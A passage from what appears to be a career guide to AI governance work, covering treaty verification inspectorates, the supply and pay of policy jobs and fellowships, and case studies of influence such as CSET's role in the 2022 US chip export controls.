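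Inspectors would also have to get faster. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. That would be quick enough to interrupt a training run that takes 20,000 chips 146 days, but two years later the same chips might need only 16 days. Inspectors who find diverted uranium can lock it up again, but copies of a finished model may already be in several countries.

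The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on sites that governments had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1990s. It now combines inspections with other information, and in many countries its inspectors can demand access to other places at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours'. But they still depend on governments to let them in. In March, the IAEA (2026) reported that it had not had access to Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for more than eight months, following the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

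In the United States, China and the three other recognised nuclear powers, the IAEA draws conclusions only about selected facilities, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. An AI agreement would have to cover the United States and China much more fully. The Soviet and American missile inspections of the 1980s are a better precedent, because each side inspected the other.

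The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is closer in another respect, because it inspects ordinary factories that make useful products. It has historically planned 241 industrial inspections a year, but only 200 a year in 2024 and 2025. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can also demand a "challenge inspection", but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Giving countries a right to inspect suspicious data centres may therefore achieve little if using that right looks like an accusation.

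### Jobs that exist now

Researchers design verification methods and look for ways to defeat them. Baker and colleagues list open problems such as predicting how much power a given training run should use, so that inspectors can recognise unexplained consumption. This requires engineering, but the Oxford Martin report also drew on political scientists and specialists in nuclear non-proliferation.

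An arms-control lawyer turns a limit such as 16 H100s into text that two hostile governments will interpret the same way. The lawyer has to decide how to count a newer chip, whether chips in a warehouse count, and whether a company may keep 16 in each of two neighbouring buildings. The text must also specify what inspectors may photograph, since data centres contain trade secrets.

Intelligence analysts look for undeclared sites. Krawec describes how each IAEA analyst follows several countries using a database that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software suggests labels and ranks items by relevance, and the analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day correcting its mistakes. She thinks an independent organisation could build a public version for AI without any government's consent, so unlike most verification projects,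 it wouldn't have to wait for a treaty.

Programme funders choose which of these people to pay. Baker and colleagues name philanthropists, national AI institutes and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, as possible funders. A funder with a small budget could pay one team to build a monitoring device and another to try to break it, because a government is unlikely to trust a device that only its inventors have tested.

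### Jobs that a treaty would create

The IAEA's safeguards department gives an idea of how many people this work takes. It has about 870 staff, including about 275 inspectors whom the agency regularly sends to sites, though heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of inspectors at 350. By either count, most of the staff do other work, such as analysis, equipment and reports. Nuclear Engineering International reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,300 sites in 2023, or roughly 50 days each if there were 275 of them.

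The size of an AI inspectorate would depend heavily on how often it inspected each data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Visiting them as often as the IAEA visits nuclear sites would take about 70 to 280 inspectors. Keeping one inspector at each site day and night, with five people sharing the shifts, would take about 1,700 to 6,600. Not all of these data centres contain AI chips, but companies have built many more since 2023.

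An AI inspector's work would resemble a national end-use check, but the operator may be acting on government orders. The OPCW expects its inspectors to be ready for routine visits, challenge inspections and investigations of alleged chemical attacks, according to its *Inspectorate Division*. An AI inspector would similarly need to be ready both to count servers and to interview staff at a laboratory under suspicion.

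A declarations officer would compare each country's list with sales records and the previous year's list, then write to the government about any gaps. The officer must also keep the lists secret, since they would show a rival's spies where to look. The OPCW's director of verification is responsible for a confidential registry and for reviewing inspection results, according to the OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*.

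A dispute panel would judge unexplained gaps in chip counts. Suppose inspectors find 1,900 chips at a site that declared 2,000 a year earlier, and the operator says the other 100 broke down. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45% a year needed replacement. At that rate, about nine of the 2,000 would have failed. The panel should ask to see the broken chips and consider whether a flood or a bad batch could explain the difference.

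If the panel finds a violation, someone still has to act on it. The IAEA reports nuclear violations to its member governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. The lawyers drafting an AI treaty would need to agree in advance on how the other parties may respond, such as by resuming their own training.

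## Demand, pay and ways into the work

The field is small today, though a treaty inspectorate might one day employ thousands of people. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 500 people working full-time on non-technical AI safety, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, and about 600 on technical research. He listed the organisations he could find, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an "intuitive guess" for each. He estimated that 50 non-technical people worked at the European AI Office, 25 at UK AISI and 10 at CAISI.

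The estimate is probably too low even for the kind of organisation he had in mind. One reader noticed that McAleese kept revising his figures for past years upwards and suggested the true number might be 50% to 100% higher, though this reader was discussing technical researchers. Another reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* thought dozens of organisations were missing.

Much of the field's apparent fivefold growth between 2022 and 2025 probably comes from counting a longer list of organisations. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was only 100 people, but he also calculates growth of about 30% a year, and at that rate a field of 500 in 2025 would have had nearly 230 people in 2022.

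The list also leaves out most of the people this work depends on. BIS isn't on it, although the bureau had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, more than McAleese's total. Most BIS staff deal with goods other than AI chips, but some decide who may buy an H100. The list also omits law firms, congressional offices, insurers and standards committees. It includes campaigners at Pause AI but not an export lawyer who classifies AI servers full-time. The figure of 500 is best read as the size of the community that describes its work as AI safety.

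Nobody seems to have published a newer count. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of hiring evidence, calls for a 2026 estimate. It also finds "close to zero" public information about what governance organisations need from new staff, so there is little evidence for any claim about shortages.

### Are non-technical people scarce?

In its guide to technical governance, 80,000 Hours argues that people with quantitative backgrounds are "badly undersupplied" and that there are far more openings than qualified candidates, but it gives no figures for either. In the nonprofit's *Survey results* (2025), however, 38 leaders of AI safety organisations had most trouble finding people with non-technical skills or backgrounds: good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI.

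*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that think tanks, nonprofits and AI companies interviewed in 2023 were looking for researchers who could run their own agenda, including policy development. Policy development means turning a broad aim into a proposal that an official could carry out. It requires judging whether a policy is worth having and working out its details, and while many people can do one of these, far fewer can do both. For chip exports, a researcher has to decide whether there should be a rule on remote access, and also what a data centre in Osaka should ask its customers.

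In newer adverts, employers look for managers and communicators. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, says in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* that the field's most in-demand roles include operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who deal with policymakers. In a 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours cites two surveys in which employers struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts. It also knows of one nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to 80 within a year, which is hard to do without managers.

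Lawyers are also in some demand, though not always for the work they might expect. GovAI's 2025 advert *General Counsel* was for the organisation's only in-house lawyer, whose work would be largely visas, lobbying rules, tax and nonprofit compliance. In 2026 the *Opportunities Board*, a job board for people in the effective altruism movement, listed two "Senior AI Fellow" posts in California's government. One was at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

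Applicant numbers make it hard to believe in a general shortage:

- Tech Policy Press, a publisher, chose nine fellows from more than 800 applicants, according to Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2025*.
- The University of Chicago chose 15 from nearly 800 for a general policy fellowship aimed at science graduates, according to Harris School of Public Policy's *Fifteen elite students selected inaugural Harris Social Impact Fellows* (2026).
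- Pivotal, an AI safety research fellowship, expected to accept about 3.5% of applicants, according to *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*.

These figures count applications, and many people apply to several programmes. If the chances were independent, someone with a 3.5% chance at each of ten programmes would have a 30% chance of at least one place. They aren't independent, because a weak writing sample hurts an applicant at every programme. Pivotal estimates that an application takes two to four hours. At three hours each, applicants spend a total of about 86 hours for every place Pivotal fills.

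Both kinds of evidence can be right if there are many beginners but few experienced people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants and that employers consider almost none of them good enough. At least a few governance fellowships did not fill all their places.

A shortage of supervisors helps to explain this. MATS Research, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lacked senior people to manage junior ones. If each senior person can supervise four beginners, an organisation with five senior people can employ at most 20, however many apply. Most of the interviews were about technical research and only a few were about governance, but the same reasoning applies to think tanks.

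Scarcity should also raise pay. Horizon, a nonprofit that places technology experts in US government offices and think tanks, paid fellows $113,000 a year in 2026 and junior fellows $75,000, according to Grantable, a database of grants. For 2027 it offers $130,000 and $78,000, a rise of 15% for experienced people and 4% for beginners. One employer's pay scale is weak evidence of scarcity, but it doesn't depend on employers' complaints or on claims by recruiters and training programmes, which have an interest in saying that the field needs more applicants.

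The outlook for beginners may be worse than the acceptance rates suggest. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* roughly estimates that 15 to 20 governance fellowships produce graduates in the "mid-hundreds" each year. If McAleese's 500 posts grow by 30%, there would be about 150 new ones, or about 300 if he missed half the field. Fellowships could therefore produce more people than the organisations on his list can hire, and many fellows would have to find work at agencies, law firms and companies outside it. That might be good for AI governance, but fellows who expect think-tank jobs should know about it.

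### What the jobs pay

The table also includes the fellowship run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with a presence in Washington. The federal and law-firm figures come from standard pay scales, and the rest from adverts.

| Post | Pay | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US federal official in Washington, entry grade with a master's degree (GS-9) | About $70,000 a year | 2025 |
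| US federal official in Washington, experienced (GS-13) | About $121,000 a year | 2025 |
| General counsel at GovAI | $150,000 to $210,000 a year | 2025 |
| First-year lawyer at a large New York firm | $225,000 a year before bonus | Scale from late 2023 |
| Horizon junior fellow | $78,000 a year | 2027 cohort |
| Horizon fellow | $130,000 a year | 2027 cohort |
| Horizon senior fellow | $190,000 or more a year | 2027 cohort |
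| GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* | $21,000 for three months | Summer 2026 |
| GovAI fellow in London | £12,000 for three months | Winter 2027 |
| IAPS fellow | $15,000 for three months, or $22,000 for a senior fellow | Summer 2026 |

A first-year lawyer at a big firm earns more than GovAI offered for a general counsel, a job that required several more years of experience. The annual figure for junior Horizon fellows is a little misleading because their first term lasts six months. They earn $39,000 unless Horizon renews the term.

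The table doesn't include AI companies. 80,000 Hours says, without giving figures, that these companies pay technical staff much more than governments and think tanks do, and that the gap widens with seniority. The same may not be true of policy staff. Candidates can check the salary ranges in job adverts, because California requires all but the smallest employers to include them and most of the big AI companies recruit there.

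The short fellowships cost more than they appear to. An official on $120,000 who resigns to take a three-month fellowship paying $15,000 loses $15,000 in pay over that period. If finding a job then takes another six months, the total loss is $75,000. Someone with savings or a working partner can take that risk more easily than someone supporting a family. A serving official therefore has good reason to ask about a secondment or a part-time place first. GovAI says it may be able to arrange a part-time place in Washington for think-tank researchers, government staff and professionals already working there on related subjects.

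### Work tests and what recruiters find missing

Most of these employers make candidates do a sample of the work. Applicants to GovAI's London fellowship first submit a written application and take an automated test of abstract reasoning, which lasts about 20 minutes. Those who pass do a paid work test at home, followed by an interview and reference checks. Horizon also uses a short paid test, and GovAI used one when it hired its general counsel.

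A typical test for a policy job might give the candidate two hours to write one page of advice for a California senator. In the scenario, the senator votes the next day on an amendment that would cut the deadline for reporting an AI safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours.

A candidate who knows a great deal about AI can still write a weak answer, one that lists arguments for and against and concludes that the senator should balance them. In a better answer, the candidate recommends a vote in the first sentence. The candidate then explains that New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, so companies that operate in both states need people on call anyway and the extra cost is small. The candidate also acknowledges that a shorter deadline will produce more false alarms, offers a fallback of a brief notice within 72 hours and a full report within 15 days, and tells the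 senator who will object.

The people MATS Research interviewed thought governance candidates mainly lacked knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong applicants didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make a rule. Interviewees also valued people who could accept partial wins and get on with those who disagreed with them. Much of this is hard to learn from reading, so they recommended internships and placements in real policy processes over solo projects.

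Respondents in the 80,000 Hours survey thought one to three years of policy work was plenty of experience, counting legal work and contributions to public consultations. They also urged applicants to publish, because an employer can judge a blog post or a memo much faster than a CV.

Experienced applicants often fail for a different reason, which employers call lack of context. According to 80,000 Hours, they may get a vague rejection after a few short answers because they hadn't shown that they understood AI safety or the organisation's priorities. Employers are partly right to screen for this, since a chief of staff who thinks advanced AI is 30 years away will write the wrong budget for an organisation that expects it in three. But the screening can also favour applicants who use familiar vocabulary. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept several fewer years of management experience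 to get someone who could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. An organisation that always makes that choice will probably have few experienced managers.

References favour insiders too. One hiring manager complained to MATS Research that "every professor says their students are brilliant", and employers preferred references from people whose judgement they already knew. Such a reference is a large part of what a fellowship provides. Some employers want to watch candidates for longer than three months, while others would prefer four-week trials so that they could assess four or five times as many people.

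### Four realistic moves

For example, a lawyer with four years at a firm that advises banks can already read a regulation closely, handle a regulator's questions and protect confidential documents, all of which are useful in AI governance. The lawyer would need to learn how developers train and test models, and then study one body of law in depth, such as export controls or the EU's AI Act. A public comment on the undefined word "significant" in the remote-access rule would be a good work sample. Realistic first jobs are on a law firm's export control team, in the new AI office at New York's Department of Financial Services or, for an EU citizen, as a legal officer in the EU's AI Office.

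An economist who has worked on competition cases can already estimate what a rule costs and what companies would do to avoid it. They would mostly need to learn about the industry, such as who makes chips, who rents them and why a customer would choose one over another. As a work sample, the economist could write a comment on the same rule's effect on short rentals, showing how the estimate changes under different assumptions. The research track of the IAPS fellowship would be a sensible first step, since fellows define a question with a supervisor and aim for a publishable paper. The *Opportunities Board* listed it in September 2026 at $18,000 for three months, in Washington, London or remotely.

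A job checking customers at a bank is useful preparation for an analyst, because people who trace owners through shell companies can trace the buyers of AI servers in the same way. They would need to learn the relevant product codes and what a data centre requires. The safest writing sample uses a case already in court, since accusing a new company in a blog post could bring a defamation suit. For example, the analyst could take the prosecutors' account of the Lui smuggling case and work out which public records might have revealed the scheme a year earlier. BIS employs export compliance specialists to do this work, and think tanks hire research assistants for it. The ability to read Chinese is one of the skills that employers find hardest to hire.

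Risk analysts have an opportunity in Europe, where companies must decide how much risk they can accept under the Code of Practice. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, lists a project by Prakriti Bandhan on this question.

Civil servants already have what the MATS interviewees found scarce, so they should be careful about giving it up. An official who knows how to get a paper through six ministries can learn the basics of AI in a few weeks. BlueDot, a training nonprofit, runs a governance course that takes six days full time. The official might then write a two-page options paper on a decision the department will face within a year, such as whether to require incident reports from developers, to support a request for a transfer or secondment. Christian Chung, a 2024 IAPS fellow, had spent more than a decade as a foreign affairs analyst for the US government.

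A junior civil service job deserves more consideration from people outside government. 80,000 Hours generally advises against one as a first step because promotion to an influential post takes a long time. That advice is reasonable for people who want to shape strategy, but less convincing for those who want to decide licence applications or check what happened to a shipment, since relatively junior staff do that work from the start.

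Job titles can mislead in all four areas. KRDO's *The AI governance confidence gap* cites a study that found one AI governance vacancy in Europe for every seven jobs building AI. Fewer than three in ten of the governance adverts named the AI Act. Most of the governance jobs counted involve managing a company's own use of AI. The article promotes a company that sells compliance software, so the numbers deserve some caution.

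### Comparing the fellowships

The programmes differ most in whether the fellow does a real job or a project.

| Programme | What fellows do | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | A full-time job in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank for up to two years (junior fellows only in think tanks) | Anyone eligible to work in the US and willing to live near Washington |
| TechCongress | A job on the staff of a member of Congress or a committee | Technologists |
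| GovAI, Washington | A three-month research project with a supervisor | People with the right to work in the US |
| GovAI, London (Applied Track) | A three-month project other than traditional research, often for a partner organisation | Applicants from any country; GovAI sponsors visas |
| IAPS | A three-month project with a mentor | Professionals who want to move into AI policy; remote places available |

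Fellowship cohorts are small. Horizon's 2025 cohort had 27 fellows, its largest until then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). IAPS grew from 12 fellows in 2024 to 29 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). TechCongress placed 15 fellows in 2026.

TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists eight fellows who worked for Democrats, six who worked for Republicans, and one who joined the House Appropriations Committee to help modernise its procedures. Alexander Koch worked on export controls and semiconductors for the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, while Elizabeth Merrigan covered AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat. Several other fellows worked on privacy or energy and had little to do with frontier AI.

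IAPS fellows do more than research. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* mentions briefings, events, technical guidelines and reviews of draft legislation. Past projects at GovAI's Applied Track include a series of policy memos and a training programme for policymakers. MATS Research also accepts governance fellows, and its *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offered $5,000 a month for ten weeks, plus housing and meals. In an expensive city, that may be worth more than a larger stipend without housing or meals.

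Horizon says that more than 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, and that it places nearly all its fellows. These self-reported figures don't show how much the fellowship helped, because Horizon selects people who might have found such jobs without it. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who only just missed a place, but no programme here seems to have published that comparison. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a figure of about 80% across several technical and governance programmes, but urges caution about it.

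The Horizon fellowship takes almost a year from application to first working day. Applications for 2027 closed on 30 August 2026, and training runs part time from January to March. Fellows look for a host organisation in April and May, and most start work in the summer. Horizon pays their salaries, which presumably helps the placement rate.

People who can't leave their jobs have other options. Horizon runs a part-time Career Accelerator from September to May, which takes a few hours a week during a four-to-six-week training period, and also holds a short workshop in Washington (Horizon, 2026). Horizon (2026) lists the White House science office, CAISI and the Heritage Foundation among the places where the previous year's workshop participants now work or have affiliations, but doesn't say how many changed jobs because of the workshop.

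The Talos Network runs an AI Policy Leaders Programme in Brussels. Employers in the 80,000 Hours survey mentioned its fellowship more often than any programme except BlueDot's courses. Europeans who complete the fellowship can apply to the AI Office, think tanks or companies that need help with the AI Act. This route may be less crowded than Washington, because European citizens who know about AI were among the hardest people for employers to find. However, the AI Office's one-year first contracts are a drawback.

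Britain has a route for people already in government. Imperial Policy Forum's *From Theory to Practice* describes 20 senior civil servants who spent nine months as AI Policy Fellows with support from Imperial College researchers. Some of their projects, such as pilot AI tools for the criminal justice system, concerned how government uses AI rather than how it regulates developers. The fellowship would still suit an official who wants to learn the subject without resigning.

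### Citizenship, clearance and party

Eligibility rules exclude more good candidates than any work test. Most US federal jobs require citizenship. A permanent resident can hold some posts in Congress and work at many think tanks, but could complete a Horizon fellowship at a think tank and still be ineligible for a job at BIS. The AI Office requires EU citizenship. For someone with neither citizenship, GovAI's London fellowship is one of the easier places to start, but its temporary visa lasts only three months.

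Jobs in intelligence, defence and parts of national security also need a security clearance, which can take many months. According to 80,000 Hours, current illegal drug use will generally disqualify an applicant. That includes marijuana, which federal law still bans even in states that have legalised it. Past use can complicate the investigation, and lying about it on the form can cause more trouble than the drug use itself.

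Party affiliation matters for political appointments and almost every job in Congress. 80,000 Hours warns that past associations with one party, including donations, effectively lock people into that party for many roles. Campaigns must publish the names of people who give them more than $200, so an office can look up an applicant's donations in a few minutes. Someone who isn't sure which party to work for should probably hold off on donating for now. Career civil service jobs, state agencies and nonpartisan fellowships leave more options open.

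This is urgent because Democrats take over both chambers when the new Congress starts on 3 January 2027. By custom, the majority party in the House controls about two-thirds of a committee's staff budget. A committee with 40 Republican and 20 Democratic staff might therefore switch to 20 Republicans and 40 Democrats, creating 20 jobs for Democrats and ending 20 for Republicans. Members who retire, such as Senator Durbin, close their offices, and their aides compete for the same vacancies.

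A Democrat who knows export controls has an unusually good chance of a committee job this winter. An experienced Republican may do better at an agency, a think tank or a state government until the next election. Outsiders of either party will have a harder time, since many of these jobs go to people the chief of staff already knows. 80,000 Hours says it isn't unusual for someone trying to enter a new part of Washington to have 20 or 30 coffee meetings. It finds state government jobs less competitive and singles out California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington state.

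### What AI may take over

The managers MATS Research interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. Their forecasts were mostly about programming. Senior engineers already got more out of AI tools because they could tell when the output was bad, while beginners tended to accept it. The interviewer acknowledged that MATS hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 hiring report had held up, so the predicted timing deserves little confidence.

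The evidence is better for legal work. *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a 2025 paper by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment in which law students did six tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. Students with AI tools were substantially more productive on five of the six. One of the tools, OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview, also introduced some invented material. Newer models are much stronger, so the gains today are probably larger. But the experiment didn't measure the effect on jobs. A firm whose junior lawyers work twice as fast might hire half as many, or it might take cases that used to be too expensive.

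Sorting documents in discovery is the junior litigator's task most exposed to automation, and American courts have accepted software for it since 2012. The equivalent tasks in policy work are summarising public comments, comparing bills and writing first drafts of background papers, which a current model can do in minutes.

Other work is safer from automation for now. A model can't hold a security clearance, inspect a warehouse in Johor or persuade a nervous official to accept proposed wording. A person also has to answer to a committee for licence decisions. The Hugging Face investigators found that AI summaries need checking by people who know what the original documents should contain.

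Most people learn to spot a bad summary by doing the dull work that AI now does. If employers stop hiring beginners to summarise comments, they will save money this year but have fewer people with that skill in 2032. A think tank could avoid some of this loss by having a new analyst read a tenth of the comments without help and compare the results with the model's. Few employers have a reason to pay for this, since a trained analyst may leave for a competitor, so the training would be a good use of a fellowship funder's money.

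## What influence these jobs have

A person can hold one of these jobs and have no influence. Most of the evidence about influence comes from case histories, often told by people who took part in them. The best documented case is probably a Washington think tank's role in the American chip controls of October 2022.

### CSET and the chip controls

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University started work on AI policy in 2019, when few officials were interested. 80,000 Hours presents CSET's work as research that was ready when the government needed it. CSET's researchers testified to Congress about hardware controls, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, later advised the president on technology and national security.

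The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) gives a more detailed account, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote CSET reports that called for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all three had joined the Biden administration. Their colleagues there had orders to start on equipment controls even before the inauguration. Several former officials call Chhabra a key architect of the policy because he got four departments to cooperate on it.

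The research also helped to answer the Treasury's objection that China would respond to controls by making its own chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), work by CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, showed that this would be very hard, mainly because China couldn't build the necessary machines.

The 2022 export controls went further than CSET had recommended. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2020, favoured controls on chipmaking equipment but called AI chips "not yet a promising target". Khan and Flynn argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that China should keep importing advanced chips, so that democracies could block sales to particular users or for particular uses. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*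 also proposed only targeted controls on chips. The 2022 rule restricted both equipment and chips, with a presumption that officials would refuse exports to China. Either the researchers changed their minds after joining the government, or their superiors wanted stricter controls.

The new controls had many other causes. The first Trump administration had already blacklisted Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of its best chipmaking machines, and used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC supplying Huawei. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, backed the controls. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100. The plan was already well under way when China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 made it urgent.

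CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security* lists other organisations that recommended equipment controls, including the congressional commission and the Center for a New American Security. The commission wasn't fully independent of CSET, though, because Matheny was a member of both.

Better evidence would include memos from 2021 showing that the Treasury changed its position after reading the analysis, or a list of machines that officials copied from a CSET report into the rule. Testimony from an opponent who lost the argument would be stronger evidence than praise from an ally. Without such evidence, it seems most likely that Washington would have imposed some controls anyway, and that CSET's people affected their timing and design. The timing mattered because officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy H100s.

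Much of CSET's influence seems to have come from its staff taking government jobs. Someone who had read only its reports would have expected a narrower rule than the one adopted. CSET is also a single success that 80,000 Hours picked after the event, and nobody has counted the think tanks whose ideas had no influence.

### How much research is wasted

Several experts warned 80,000 Hours that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless. Results take years, and even when a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a particular paper made a difference or whether the policy was good.

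Suppose officials use one report in twenty, and one in five of those changes a decision, so that one report in a hundred makes a difference. If 60% of these changes are for the better and 40% are for the worse, and all are equally large, the net benefit is one good change per 500 reports. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a researcher should ask early which official could use a paper, and for which decision. Research can still be worth funding at these odds if the one good change is as large as the chip controls.

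Some useful research has no visible result. CSET's 2020 brief also advised against new controls on general-purpose AI software while the Commerce Department was considering controls on AI. If that advice prevented a bad rule, its influence would be hard to prove because there is no rule to cite.

### Is implementation the bottleneck?

80,000 Hours considers implementation a bigger bottleneck than ideas. Implementation here means getting the details right, handling disputes between agencies and drafting language that holds up. The history of chip controls partly supports this view. When the Trump administration blacklisted Huawei in 2019, companies kept selling to it by arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports. Officials needed another year to close the gap. In 2023, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip about as good as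 the A800, but three other agencies and the White House refused. In both cases the idea already existed, and a small number of officials decided how much it would achieve.

In 2025 the obstacle was decisions made at more senior levels. By September, BIS had lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences, and approvals had slowed sharply. Officials elsewhere drafted controls on chip-design software without involving the bureau's staff. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump directly, and Trump dropped the ban on the H20 chip in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Even a skilled licensing officer could not have changed these decisions. Implementation work probably has most effect when leaders want a policy to succeed, or when they aren't paying attention to it.

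### Government, think tank or company

| | Access | Freedom to speak | When the employer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Draft rules, licence data, sometimes intelligence | Little, especially on current decisions | An appointee can lose the job at once; a career official can object internally, then has to carry out the decision or leave |
| Think tank | By invitation | Usually wide, within limits set by managers and funders | The researcher can often publish elsewhere |
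| AI company | Unreleased models and the people who decide on releases | Limited by confidentiality and loyalty | The employee can argue, leave or, in some cases, report to a regulator |

People in government have the most direct influence but can lose it suddenly. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, the senior official for technology on the National Security Council, months after appointing him. The administration later closed Feith's directorate, which had played a key role in designing the chip controls. Others leave by choice. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan and Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, both planned to leave.

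Researchers at think tanks can get a quick reaction without any formal power. After Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation published a report on chip smuggling that criticised Nvidia, the company asked to meet him within an hour. But these researchers also have managers and donors to consider. In 2017 New America parted with Barry Lynn, who ran its team on monopolies, after he praised a European fine on Google, one of its funders. New America denied that Google was the reason and blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues.

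AI companies sometimes tolerate public disagreement. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, had supported Anthropic, a competitor, in court against the Trump administration. Changing a decision by one's own employer is harder. Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reported that at least two senior people resigned from OpenAI, citing values and principles, after it had agreed to supply the Pentagon.

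A resignation can have more effect outside the company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks Coxon's departure and the Hugging Face hacks did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action on AI. Most resignations don't get this much attention.

### Moving between government and companies

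Chhabra now runs national security policy at Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he argued for further controls on chipmaking components and servicing. Such controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so an official who hears this advice has to separate conviction from commercial interest. Chhabra held similar views before he joined the company.

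Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, left the administration in August 2025. Ten months later he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team on frontier policy and the company's internal governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). AI companies also hire from think tanks. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had led the Carnegie Endowment, became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (The Next Web, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*).

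American law restricts such moves less than many people assume. Former officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific case, such as a licence application, that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving, and the most senior may not for two years. Serving officials who are seeking a job with a company must stay out of matters that affect its finances.

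A general regulation doesn't normally count as a specific case, so the person who drafted the whole chip rule may be free to lobby on it after a year, or immediately if the post was junior enough. The officer who handled an Nvidia licence, however, can never represent Nvidia on that licence. The law also generally lets former officials advise their new colleagues behind the scenes, and the company may value this advice most.

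Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and his chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, both went to work with Anthropic. Britain's advisory committee on business appointments banned both from lobbying for two years, according to City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll*. The committee could not punish anyone who ignored a ban, and the government has since closed it and moved its work elsewhere.

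Matt Clifford, the main author of Britain's AI plan, joined Anthropic a year after leaving Downing Street and will lead its work with governments outside the United States. He will also remain chair of a state-backed research agency, according to the Greek news site Dnews. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy objected that inside knowledge of such a sensitive policy gives a company a huge advantage. Clifford replied that countries want real control over AI and that his job is to make Anthropic a genuine partner in this, which may be true but doesn't address Brake's objection about inside knowledge.

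### Who pays for the advice

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, provides a large share of the money for AI policy research and fellowships. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave CSET $55 million to get started and has supported Horizon and GovAI. 80,000 Hours, which published the best-known account of CSET's success, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder too. The Wire China and the Carnegie Endowment independently support the main facts of that account.

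In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through Horizon. Critics argued that the donors were steering lawmakers' attention towards catastrophic risks and away from present harms such as discrimination. Some on the left added that the same network had pushed Washington into an economic conflict with China.

Fellowship programmes and the offices that use them usually reply that the office is in charge, since it interviews the fellow, sets the work and can ignore the advice. Funders can also point out that Congress pays too little to attract many technical experts, and that companies will gladly supply the expertise instead. For example, the three largest American makers of chip equipment hired a well-known lobbyist and sent Congress and the agencies many letters about the 2022 controls.

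This is a good answer to the charge that donors control fellows, but a weaker answer to the charge that donors influence who applies and gets chosen. A senator who interviews five candidates from one programme may hear similar concerns from all five. Offices could reduce the problem by recruiting from several programmes and disclosing who pays each fellow.

### Ways to do harm

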